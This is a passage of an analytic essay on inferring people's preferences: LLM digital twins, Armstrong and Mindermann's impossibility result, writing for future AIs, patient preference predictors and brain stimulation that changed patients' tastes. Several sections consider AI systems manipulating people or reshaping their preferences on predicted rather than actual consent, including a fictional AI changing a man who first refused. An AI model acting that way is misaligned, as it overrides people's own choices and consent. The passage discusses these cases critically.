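These models are old. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the other three have only seven or eight billion parameters. Di Cursi and colleagues say that newer models may do better, especially with long texts. The test itself is also open to question. *InterviewSim* (2026) notes that simulated people's questionnaire results can change substantially when the questions are reordered, and that matching someone's trait scores does not show that a twin would say what she would say.

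### Predicting which messages a person finds helpful

Knowing which message would work on someone is more useful to a persuader than knowing their openness score. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether a model can predict this. The study used data from 301 young smokers who were trying to quit or planning to, each of whom had rated ten messages about giving up smoking on five-point scales. The researchers gave a language model each smoker's profile and seven of their ratings, and had it predict the other three.

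The best twins predicted the exact rating 49% of the time for a message's content, 45% for how much it would help with cravings, and 49% for how much it would help with quitting. Methods that did not use the person's own past ratings were right at most 39% of the time. When the researchers merged the five ratings into negative, neutral and positive, the best twins were right 66% to 75% of the time.

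This is a larger gain from personal information than most of the persuasion trials found, probably because the information was close to what the model had to predict. But some of the gain may come from how people usually rate messages rather than from what the messages said. A woman who rated all seven messages "very good" will probably rate the eighth the same, and anyone could predict that without knowing why she liked them. The researchers did not compare the twins with a simple rule that repeats a person's usual rating. They also measured only how helpful the smokers expected the messages to be, not whether anyone smoked less.

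### One essay and three readings

Even a twin that predicted everything a person said and did might not reveal what that person wanted. Suppose a man who has lived in London for twenty years publishes an essay about longing for a cottage by the sea. He could afford one, but he never moves. At least three explanations fit these facts.

| What he wants | How he reasons | What would help him |
|---|---|---|
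| To live by the sea | Badly: he keeps putting off large decisions | Encouragement to move |
| To live in London and daydream about the sea | Well: he has exactly what he wants | Leaving him alone |
| To stay in London and have readers admire him | Badly: their praise has half convinced him that he wants to move | A warning not to act on the essay |

More evidence may not help us choose between these explanations. If he writes a second essay, he may still be procrastinating, daydreaming or enjoying the praise. If he tells us he really wants to move, that fits procrastination, but a daydreamer or a man who had come to believe his own essay might say the same.

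Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this problem. They describe a person as a reward function, *R*, paired with a planner, *p*. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into behaviour, *π*, so *p*(*R*) = *π*, and it contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees *π* and wants to work out *R*.

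Any reward function can fit the man's behavior, because the planner paired with it could ignore it and always produce *π*. With such a planner, he would behave exactly as he does now whether he loved the sea, hated it or was indifferent to it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not rule out such an absurd planner either. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that could express it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the man's behaviour, and some absurd ones contain hardly anything else. One is that he wants nothing and acts by fixed rules. Another is that in every situation he wants only to do precisely what he does. A realistic account of his goals and biases would take a longer program. Reversing both the goals and the planner in that account, so that he wants the opposite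 and is very bad at getting it, adds almost nothing to its length. Favouring simplicity would therefore tend to lead to an absurd account, and could not separate the realistic one from its opposite.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and claim only that their result holds for reasonable languages, but nobody has precisely defined "reasonable" here.

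The proof assumes that the observer can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly, so a superintelligence with a flawless twin would face the same problem. It would need a normative assumption, one about what people want or how they reason that doesn't come from observation alone. We might assume, for example, that people usually mean what they say when they are calm and have nothing to gain. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that we already share many such assumptions. We can therefore judge sensibly what our friends want, but we rely on those assumptions as well as the evidence.

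A scan of the man's brain would give us evidence beyond his behaviour. It might show dread whenever he pictured the removal van. But we would still have to decide whether the dread meant he did not want to move or was keeping him from a move he wanted.

The choice of account also affects what counts as manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI may be manipulating someone when it pushes her into situations where she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. If an AI talks the man into buying the cottage, it has helped him overcome a bad habit on the first account, but on the second the same conversation has led him into an expensive mistake.

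An AI whose only goal was to get the man to buy the cottage would have to predict what he would do after each thing it might say, but not determine which account was true. Similarly, the machine in the earlier example had to predict when Ruth would sign up for Italian. As with the shopper who switched to mint toothpaste, the purchase alone would not show whether anyone had reshaped the man's preferences.

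### What public writing leaves out

Even if people roughly mean what they write, as most of us assume, their public writing can give a misleading picture of them, because they choose their readers, their subjects, and how they want to appear.

*TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models given a record of someone's earlier words could pick that person's real reply from four options. The records came from a Chinese microblog, Telegram channels and characters in novels. The models did best with the characters, perhaps because novelists keep their characters consistent, or because the researchers chose the wrong options differently for each source. On a subset of the questions, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time and a majority vote of human readers was right 66% of the time. Since the human vote was wrong about a third of the time, the records may not contain enough information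 to identify the real reply. People also write differently for different readers, and these tests did not check whether what someone writes for strangers predicts what they tell their family.

Self-presentation affects both the writing used to build a twin and the test of its accuracy. Peng and colleagues found that correlations between people's answers and their twins' were lower on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, and the twins seemed to favour that answer. But the people's answers were also self-descriptions. If a woman exaggerates her generosity both in her posts and in a questionnaire, a twin that repeats the exaggeration will be scored as accurate.

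People also tend not to write about what they take for granted. A devoted father might publish three hundred posts about cycling and none about his children. A twin built from those posts could predict his opinions about bicycles accurately but miss the preference that matters most to him. Zhang and Ma found that the relevance of personal information mattered a great deal when twins predicted answers to a personality questionnaire. A selection of closely related facts worked almost as well as all the available information, while demographic facts did much worse. This may be why a fifth of an interview was still so useful for Park's twins, since the interviewer had asked about many parts of a person's life.

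Finally, a person's writing goes out of date. Park's participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks, probably mostly because people are inconsistent rather than because their views had changed. Over ten years, real changes of view would add to this. A man who wrote passionately about politics at twenty-five and then stopped may have changed his mind, lost interest or had less time to write after having children. Models may also make poor use of dates. Zhang and Ma gave digital twins the date of a survey conducted during the COVID-19 pandemic and a description of what was happening at the time, but this barely affected the twins' accuracy. However, that test concerned the date of the questions, not the age of the writing.

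Preferences inferred from a person's public writing are fair evidence of what she was willing to tell certain readers at a certain time, but weaker evidence of what she would choose today in private. Whether anyone may act on those preferences in her name is a separate question.

### What better models could fix

Several of the twins' faults lie in the models. A better model could vary its answers more, rely less on stereotypes and reproduce ordinary human mistakes. There are signs of progress on the last of these. Zhang and Ma tested whether twins showed 16 known effects in human judgement. One recent model, DeepSeek V4-Flash, reproduced 11 of them, while the others reproduced between five and seven.

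Predictions about individuals have improved less. Peng and colleagues built most of their twins with GPT-4.1, and switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. Their highest correlation from any set-up was 0.23. The data may be partly responsible, because 500 answers about personality and reasoning may contain little information about whether someone would share a particular article. If so, more relevant data would help more than a more intelligent model, as the smokers' past ratings did.

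No model can recover a preference that left no trace in the text, though it can estimate it from what similar people want. More text of the same kind may not help, since another three hundred posts about cycling would still not mention the father's children. His private letters might mention them. But even with a complete record of his words, we could not tell which of his wishes were mistakes without some assumption about how he reasons.

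A superintelligence could ask the person questions, so it would not have to rely on old writing. The answers would fill many of the gaps, but not those where the person has no preference yet, as with the pyramids and the panda.

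## Inferred preferences that speak for writers and patients

Even if a model could predict a person's preferences accurately, that would not settle whether anyone may act on its predictions in her name. Some writers publish with future AI systems in mind, hoping those systems will take the writers' wishes into account. A group of bioethicists has proposed a model that doctors could use to predict what an unconscious patient would choose.

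### Writing for AIs

Developers train language models largely on text from the internet, so whatever a person publishes there may influence later models. In *You Should Write More Online*, Gwern argues that people who don't publish are erasing their values and preferences from those models. In the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview* (2024), he calls writing a vote on the future of AI. He tries to write more about his preferences and judgements because he thinks an AI could not replace them even in principle. He says an AI can't decide for him which ice cream he likes, and if it did, the choice would be worthless because the preference would not be his. His guide for other writers, *Writing for LLMs So They Listen*, recommends recording unusual preferences in particular, presumably because a model will already expect the common ones.

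The economist Tyler Cowen gives more worldly reasons to write for AIs in his newspaper column *Consider your words carefully, AI is listening* (2025). He uses language models at least ten times as much as Google and expects others to follow, so he thinks a writer who persuades a model even slightly will influence many people. He also thinks that writing for AIs is most people's best chance of intellectual immortality, since their great-grandchildren could ask a model what they thought. He advises writers to record what upsets them and what they treasure. Marginal Revolution's *Joshua Rothman on the future of reading* (2025) quotes an account of Cowen's own efforts, which include posts about his life between the ages of four and seven for future AI biographers.

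In *Writing For The AIs*, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubts that a good essay in favour of atheism would make future AIs more likely to be atheists. He expects companies to train their models to be neutral about religion, whatever the essay says. If they didn't, and an AI averaged everything it had read, his essay would make almost no difference among so much religious writing. If a superintelligence thought the question through for itself, it would soon get far beyond anything he could add. The essay would matter only if the AI did something between averaging and reasoning for itself, and he knows of no good reason to expect that.

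One Astral Codex Ten reader replied that a superintelligence has to develop from a less capable system, which can still learn from human writers. Nobody knows whether that influence would last. According to *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening* in The American Scholar, it might compound as each generation of models passes it on, or fade as models come to rely more on their own reasoning.

Alexander's argument is also weaker against Gwern's advice than against the essay on atheism. A superintelligence might think of every argument for atheism without his help, but it would need evidence about a particular woman to know that she prefers the sound of rain to music. Its intelligence would therefore not make her record of that preference redundant, though the preference could still be lost among billions of others.

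His other objection also applies to preferences. He distinguishes basic principles, such as freedom and fairness, from the tastes and ways of life people build on them. An AI that cared enough to consult people's values would already have to hold the basic principles. On a liberal view, people shouldn't impose their tastes and ways of life on others. He is unsure whether he should get a say if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love. An acquaintance who was collecting great books to train an AI in human wisdom invited him to suggest one, and he couldn't think what to recommend.

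### Whether a body of writing is a vote

Alexander considers an AI that has a few principles of its own and settles the remaining questions by a vote of everyone who has ever lived. He doubts that a whole career of writing would be the best way to vote, since a short list of moral opinions might be enough.

Counting words would also give a strange result. In a town of 1,000 people, for example, ten bloggers might oppose building a sea wall and have published a million words each, while the other 990 people support it and have published 2,000 words each. The bloggers are 1% of the town, but they wrote 83% of the words. An AI that averaged over text would conclude that the town firmly opposed the wall. It could correct for this by counting each author once, but then the bloggers' extra writing would give them no extra influence, and people who had published nothing would still not be counted.

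Voters also know what question they are answering. A woman who posts angrily about her mother's last weeks in hospital has not voted on how doctors should treat other patients or herself. She also can't withdraw her post from a model already trained on it as easily as she can vote differently at the next election.

The American Scholar defends the comparison with voting by arguing that people vote because they think it important to express their wishes, even though one vote rarely changes a result. That is a good reason to write, but it doesn't oblige anyone to do what the writer wanted. Writing is closer to sending a letter to a public inquiry, which should read the letter fairly and may learn something from it, but doesn't owe the writer any particular outcome.

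An accurately inferred preference has roughly that much authority over matters that affect everyone. People have a much stronger claim to decide what happens to their own bodies, so an inferred preference might carry more weight in a hospital.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with a 26-year-old woman whose brain is severely damaged after her heart stops. Six months later, she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on a feeding tube. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep her alive.

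In many countries, the relatives' task in such a case is substituted judgement, which means choosing as the patient would if she were able to. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a factual question about what she would have decided and a moral claim that this is the right decision.

Relatives often guess wrong about what treatment a patient would want. Researchers test this by asking a patient what she would want in an imagined emergency, then asking her relative to guess her answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). Surrogates guessed correctly 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates whom patients had chosen did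 no better than those assigned by law, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference.

A high score can hide a failure to identify people with unusual preferences, as it did with digital twins. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* reports a study in which 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke.

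| | Patients who wanted the drug | Patients who refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate guessed "yes" | 191 | 4 |
| Surrogate guessed "no" | 4 | 1 |

The surrogates were right 96% of the time but identified only one of the five patients who would have refused. If the same answers had been paired at random, about 95% would have matched.

Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014, as *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts. Researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, their values and the treatment they would want in various emergencies. A statistical model would then use the answers of people similar to an incapacitated patient to estimate what she would want. Critics objected that this would treat her as a typical member of a group. Most women of her age and background might refuse a feeding tube that she would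 have wanted.

Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a personalised version, the P4. Developers would train a general language model further on the patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and, ideally, answers to questions about treatment. They could repeat the medical material more often during training so that it counted for more than, say, her shopping history. Doctors and relatives could then ask the model what she would want, how strongly, and how much she would want her family involved.

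### What the tests have found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) reports the first working predictor of this general kind. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, another on information likely to appear in medical records, and a third on more detailed information about the person's preferences. All three predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

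That is only slightly better than the 68% in the older review, and the two figures come from different questions. The comparison with partners is more informative, because the models and the partners were predicting the wishes of people in the same sample. But the models learned from survey answers, not from anyone's private or published writing, so the study doesn't test the central idea of the P4.

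Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they have not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype. The National University of Singapore's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early version. The figure comes from the developers, and agreement would be weaker evidence than a correct prediction if participants had seen the system's answer before giving their own.

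Better tests still won't fully show whether a model is right about patients in real emergencies, because they compare its predictions with what healthy, or at least competent, people say about imagined ones. We can't ask patients who die whether the model was right, and although we can ask those who recover, their illness may have changed their minds.

### A prediction is not a decision

Some critics hold that a machine can't respect a patient's autonomy because it can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that we don't demand this of relatives. If a man correctly reports what his wife recently told him she wanted, we don't object that he never understood why she wanted it.

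This is a good reply to the demand for understanding, but the husband in the example is passing on what his wife had decided and told him, not predicting it. A model that infers her wishes from her emails about gardening and politics may be describing a decision she never made. She may never have thought about feeding tubes, or may have thought about them and been unable to decide. In either case, the model can only estimate what she would have said if asked.

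Sometimes the model would find a real statement. Earp and colleagues quote an imagined case in which it points to a 1990 email from a man called John. Saddened that his friend's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, John wrote that he would never want to be kept alive like that. His family could read the email and judge how much weight to give it, but they could do the same if an ordinary search had found it. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* turns this into a dilemma. If a patient's writing contains clear evidence of her wishes, people can consult it directly, and if it doesn't, the model has no reliable evidence to use.

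The dilemma leaves out the cases in between. A woman might have made forty passing remarks over ten years about independence, pain, religion and her grandmother's nursing home. None would settle the question alone, and no relative would remember them all, but together they might point clearly one way. A model could be useful if it showed people the remarks as well as its conclusion. Nobody has yet established empirically whether it can combine them reliably.

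### Consent to the use of her words

The patient may also never have agreed to let anyone use her writing in this way. Earp and colleagues would prefer that people be asked in advance whether they want a P4, what material it may use and how much its answers should count. For patients who were never asked, they list four options: get permission from a relative, use only public material, go ahead regardless, or not use the model. They don't choose between these, but say hospitals should at first follow existing law and ethical standards.

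Using public material avoids reading her private letters, but it doesn't mean she agreed to its use. Someone who follows Cowen's advice has invited AI systems to learn what he treasures, but he hasn't asked a hospital to consult his blog about whether to keep him alive. Gwern also told Patel that people can write as the person they would like to become. That may be a good way to improve oneself, but a hospital that treated the result as a record of the writer's wishes could misjudge what the writer wants.

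Some patients will object to the method itself. A woman might want her family to guess, even if they are likely to guess badly, because she wants people who love her to make the decision. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning how often relatives are mistaken, but that is a large minority to overrule. The P4 is supposed to predict this kind of preference too, which is circular because the model would help decide whether she would have wanted anyone to consult it.

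Ballantyne and Style, two of the critics whom Earp and colleagues answer, suggest a better use for a P4, which is to draft an advance directive while the patient is still well. She could correct and approve this document, which sets out what treatment she would want. Most people never write a directive, and this would make it easier while leaving the decision to her. She might approve a persuasive draft too readily, but she could at least read it and object to what it says.

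### When the writing no longer fits

John's email about someone else's stroke shows how he felt that day, but not what he would choose decades later with a different illness and a one-in-four chance of recovery. Earp and colleagues rightly reply that advance directives also go out of date, and that a P4 could include what a patient wrote last month. But a patient who writes a directive is at least trying to answer the question that doctors now face, whereas a recent email may be no more relevant than an old one.

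Records of past treatment can also mislead a model about what patients want. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders telling doctors not to resuscitate them. This reflects cultural differences and a history of mistrust. A model trained on these records might predict that a Black patient wants every possible treatment, when she actually wanted protection from doctors who might give up on her too soon. If she came to trust her doctors, she might choose differently.

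Earp and colleagues' most general reply is that a P4 needs to be compared only with relatives, who are also fallible. This is persuasive if relatives use the P4 as advice they can reject, but less so if it replaces them. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using a predictor, but a common view among those interviewed was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made.

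### Actual, advance and hypothetical consent

A patient gives actual consent when she agrees now to a particular treatment. She gives advance consent when she agrees beforehand, for a situation in which she may be unable to answer. Hypothetical consent means that she would agree if someone asked her under certain conditions, so it involves no act of consent on her part.

A prediction can be evidence only of hypothetical consent. If a man would have sold his bicycle for £100, and a neighbour who knows this takes it and leaves £100 on the doorstep, the neighbour has still taken it without permission. A more accurate prediction wouldn't change that, because the owner's right to refuse doesn't depend on whether he would have used it.

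Hypothetical consent has more force in an emergency. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious woman who is bleeding to death, partly because she would almost certainly agree. The surgeon can't wait until she wakes up to ask her, and doing nothing would also be a decision about her life, one she would probably reject. The patient in the vegetative state is in a similar position, since doctors must either continue feeding her or stop.

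A person can also give authority to a prediction in advance. If she signs a document saying that doctors should follow the model when her family disagrees, they have her consent to do so, just as they would if she had named her sister to decide for her. Her signature gives the prediction its authority, although the model's accuracy is a reason for her to sign.

### A predicted yes to a change of preferences

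Now suppose a machine predicts that Helen, an accountant who dislikes her job, would agree to let it make her love accountancy. Helen is awake and competent, so the machine can ask her. Nothing terrible will happen if it waits for an answer, and leaving her preferences alone is an acceptable default. So none of the reasons for relying on hypothetical consent in an emergency apply.

The prediction is also incomplete unless it specifies the conditions under which Helen would agree. She might say yes on a Sunday evening when she is dreading the week ahead, but no on holiday while reading about carpentry courses. The machine could truthfully report that she "would agree" even if she would do so only on a Sunday. CelestAI could have made a similar report about Lars, who would have refused at the start but agreed after a month of misery. Requiring the person to be calm, informed and free from pressure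 would exclude some of these cases, but an independent judge would have to decide whether the requirement was met, as with the rule against hacking Lars.

Errors would matter a great deal if the machine acted without asking. Suppose that 5% of a million people who dislike their jobs would agree to the change under fair conditions, and that the machine correctly identifies 90% of those who would agree and 90% of those who would refuse. It would change 45,000 people who would have agreed and 95,000 who would have refused, so about two-thirds of the people it changed would have refused.

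The machine's developers might never find out that it had misjudged someone's preferences. A patient who recovers after unwanted treatment can complain, and researchers can use her complaint to improve the model. But an accountant who now loves accountancy may have no complaint, so asking people afterwards would make the machine look far more accurate than it was.

Helen could give advance consent to one specific change, as a smoker might ask a doctor to remove his craving. Authorising every change that the machine predicts she would agree to would be riskier. If the first change made her more compliant, the machine would predict agreement to a second that she would have rejected when she signed. Her authorisation should therefore cover only changes she would have accepted when she signed it, and even then she would be trusting the machine to keep an accurate record of her preferences at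 that time.

A predicted refusal is easier to act on. If the machine predicts that Helen would say no, it has a good reason to leave her preferences alone, and it needs no permission to do that. If the prediction is wrong, she misses a change she would have liked, but she can still ask for it.

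## Patients whose preferences changed under brain stimulation

Electrodes in the brain have changed what some patients want, usually as a side effect of treating something else. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them by wires under the skin to a small device in the chest, which sends a current through them. Doctors mostly use it for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders that drugs no longer control, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Nobody knows exactly how it works. One hypothesis is that the current silences the neurons around the electrode, much as destroying them would, but only while it flows. Doctors can adjust the current or switch it off. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) explains that most of the psychological effects fade within a few hours of switching it off.

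### Two patients

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease who entered hospital with mania caused by brain stimulation, three years after his electrodes were implanted. He was behaving chaotically, had megalomania and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors changed the settings, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. No intermediate setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms. He could live in a nursing home without effective stimulation or in a psychiatric ward with it. When he was unstimulated, his doctors considered him competent to decide, and in that state he chose the stimulation and the ward. He then entered a long-stay ward under legal commitment.

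It is hard to say how much the mania changed his preferences. He may have run up debts because he cared less about being solvent, or because he believed he was about to be rich.

The second case is more clearly a change of preference. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a man it calls Mr. B., who had suffered from OCD for 46 years. Surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward. Within six months, his score on a standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and assertive, and started calling himself "Mr. B. II".

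Music had never mattered much to one patient, and his taste had stayed the same for decades. He liked Dutch-language songs, the Beatles and, above all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after his surgery for brain stimulation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, listened to almost nothing else for years, and never tired of it. But whenever his stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and went back to his old favourites.

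This switching back is good evidence that the current sustained his new taste, although it happened by accident. The report describes no test in which doctors turned the device on and off without his knowledge. To explain the effect, Mantione and colleagues suggest that the nucleus accumbens might itself encode musical preferences, or that stimulation might alter how it works with other regions to process rhythm and tone. They doubt that Cash was a new obsession, because Mr. B. felt no anxiety before listening and no discomfort when he couldn't.

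The paper also suggests that he liked Cash because he had become more confident. The songs made him feel like the hero of a film, which fit his new view of himself as "Mr. B. II." If so, the stimulation caused the preference indirectly, by changing his mood and self-image.

### Whether anyone could do this on purpose

Mr. B.'s doctors were trying only to treat his OCD, and he became devoted to Johnny Cash after happening to hear a Cash song on the radio. If the station had played something else that day, he might have become devoted to another singer, or to none. His case supports the claim that direct rewriting can change what someone likes for its own sake, without giving him any reason. The strong form of the claim about superintelligence requires much more, because someone would have to be able to choose the new preference in advance.

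To show that, researchers would have to name a preference beforehand, produce it, check that the person's other preferences had stayed the same, and repeat the result in other people. A stimulator is a poor tool for this. According to Meier and D'Sa, it can affect a patient's mood, tolerance of risk, verbal fluency and speed of thought. A taste for one singer is also very different from a father's love for his children, and Mr. B. had cared so little about music that few of his other preferences conflicted with the new one. A superintelligence might have much finer instruments, but these two cases don't show how precisely anyone could use them.

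### How common such changes are

Case reports are a poor guide to how often brain stimulation changes preferences, because doctors rarely write up patients whose preferences stayed the same. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that stimulation changes personality, identity or autonomy. They argued that ethicists treated the idea as established, although few studies of patients supported it. This mistake could harm patients, who may refuse an operation that would help them because they fear becoming someone else.

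Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accepted that claims should match the evidence, but thought that this only weakened the claim that stimulation changes personality and did not refute it. One well-documented case can show that a change is possible, even if it is rare. Another reply, *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes*, stressed that Parkinson's disease and the drugs for it can themselves change mood and personality. A patient who is different after surgery may therefore have changed for reasons unrelated to the electrodes.

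The complaint about evidence still has merit. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 publications from the previous ten years. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries or similar pieces, ten were interview studies, and only two were original articles with quantitative data.

Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025), in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, asked 17 Parkinson's patients with stimulators, and a close relative of each, which of 44 characteristics had increased or decreased since the treatment began. Twelve patients reported becoming less extraverted, and 14 relatives reported an increase in neuroticism. A relative would count towards the 14 even if they marked only one of the eight neuroticism items as increased and the other seven as unchanged. Relatives also reported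 more neuroticism in 11 of 15 patients who received drugs through a pump instead of stimulation, so much of the change may have come from the illness.

*Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function* (Arten and Hamdan, 2025) compared 23 patients who had both stimulators and drugs with 23 who had only drugs. The stimulated patients were less extraverted, but the groups did not differ on the other four personality traits measured. The stimulated patients had also been ill for longer, an average of 17 years compared with about nine, and nobody had measured their personalities before surgery.

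Mania is more clearly connected to the current. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive disorder* (2026) lists small trials in which hypomania, a milder form, appeared in three of eight patients and two of four. Doctors can often relieve it by reducing the current or using a different contact on the electrode, according to *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024), though relief left the man with Parkinson's disease bedridden.

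Nearly all of this research concerns personality and mood. A questionnaire about extraversion would not have detected Mr. B.'s new taste, so nobody knows how often stimulation changes what people prefer.

### Which patient should decide

The man with Parkinson's disease was asked to decide with the stimulation off, because he was competent then and too manic to weigh his options with it on. His decision was still odd, because he used his competence to give it up. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, reports that two philosophers disagreed about why the decision mattered. Kraemer thought it had less to do with autonomy than with authenticity, while Glannon discussed it in terms of autonomy. Richter finds this kind of interpretation somewhat speculative, since Kraemer's rests on one patient's testimony.

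If a patient is competent with the stimulator on and with it off, but wants different things in each state, assessing her competence doesn't show which choice to follow. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and then develops bowel cancer. With the device on, she is in low spirits and chooses a simple operation that would improve her quality of life but leave the cancer in place. With the device off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer. Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to proceed.

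| What the doctors could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Follow the choice she makes in her usual state | Her usual settings may change later |
| Follow her latest choice | She may have spent little time in that state |
| Follow her earliest choice | She had the least time to learn and reflect |
| Show her the reasons she gave in the other state, then ask again | She always reads them with the device either on or off |
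| Change the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one in both states | There may be no such treatment |

Meier and D'Sa don't choose between the patient's stimulated and unstimulated preferences, because the choice depends on disputed theories of what makes a preference authentic. For Mr. B., treating the unstimulated patient as the real one would mean favoring the preferences he had while suffering from OCD. *Becoming more oneself?*, which presents the experiences of 18 OCD patients, discusses how difficult it is to define personality change in people with psychiatric disorders.

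Showing the woman her own reasons seems the most useful of the five, even though she can never read them from a neutral position. If she reads that she expected to cope with the recovery, and finds that she disputes none of the facts and has only become gloomier, she has reason to distrust the gloom. She has reason to trust her present choice if she finds that she had overlooked something, such as how long she would be in hospital. The method takes a lot of clinicians' time, but the decision may determine how long she lives.

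### Approval that the current helped to produce

People with OCD often say they feel like themselves again after successful surgery, according to *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery* (2025). In *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) argue that stimulation can alter a patient's story about himself without making him a numerically different person, and that the ethical significance of the change depends on whether the patient finds it disruptive or liberating.

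Mania is a problem for this test because a man who feels magnificent when manic may well find the mania liberating while his debts grow. Patients can also misjudge subtler changes. In the study by Scharfenort and colleagues, eight of the 17 stimulated patients thought they had become more agreeable, while some of the relatives thought the patients had become less agreeable.

It would also be a mistake to ignore all approval that comes after a change, such as the gratitude of a woman who can finally leave the house. We can instead ask whether the patient is judging by standards she had before the change. Mr. B. wanted relief from his OCD before the operation, so his satisfaction with that relief is evidence that the treatment gave him what he wanted. His delight in Johnny Cash, like Lars's contentment as a pony, is evidence only that his preferences changed, though that doesn't make the new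 taste bad for him.

Doctors can also ask for the patient's approval while the current is off. The man with Parkinson's disease approved of his stimulated life while unstimulated, so his mania could not have produced the approval. But both of his options were bad, and he would presumably have refused the mania if he could have walked without it.

### Weighing the person before against the person after

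Approval given before a change has a different weakness. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that someone facing a transformative experience can't choose by imagining how good her new life would be, because she doesn't know what it would be like and would be judging it by preferences she is about to lose. Paul suggested that she could choose according to whether she wants to discover who she would become. That is a reasonable way to think about having a child, but it offers less guidance if someone else can design the person she would become.

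Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats the problem as combining the preferences a person has at different times, much as a committee might combine its members' preferences. Each possible life is scored by a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would rate it. Pettigrew doesn't think rationality dictates a single set of weights.

Suppose a stimulator would make Clara, an amateur violinist, much more cheerful but end her interest in music. She now rates life without the stimulator at 6 out of 10 and life with it at 1. If she refuses it, she will still rate her life at 6 in later years. If she accepts it, she will rate her new life at 9. The scores, excluding those of her past self, are as follows:

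| Weight on Clara now | Weight on Clara later | Score without the device | Score with the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 6 | 3 |
| 50% | 50% | 6 | 5 |
| 37.5% | 62.5% | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 75% | 6 | 7 |

She should refuse if her present self gets more than 37.5% of the weight, and accept if it gets less. Giving weight to her past self can change the answer again. Suppose that at twenty she would have rated a life with the violin at 9 and a life without it at 0. If her past self gets 20% of the weight, her present self 20% and her future self 60%, refusing scores 6.6 and accepting scores 5.6, so she should refuse. With the same three-to-one ratio of future to present weight but no weight on her past self, she should accept.

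The calculation makes the disagreement clear but doesn't resolve it. It also assumes that a 9 from the cheerful Clara means as much as a 9 from Clara today, when the device may only have made her rate more generously. And anyone who can control her future ratings can influence the result. With equal weights and a scale that stops at 10, even a perfect rating would bring the device's score only to 5.5. But if the scale had no upper limit, a designer could make the changed Clara rate her life at 20, and the score would rise to 10.5. Giving no weight to ratings that the device produced would prevent this, but would also exclude the gratitude of patients whose OCD has gone. Pettigrew's method therefore needs a separate judgement about which future preferences should count.

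### What an off switch adds

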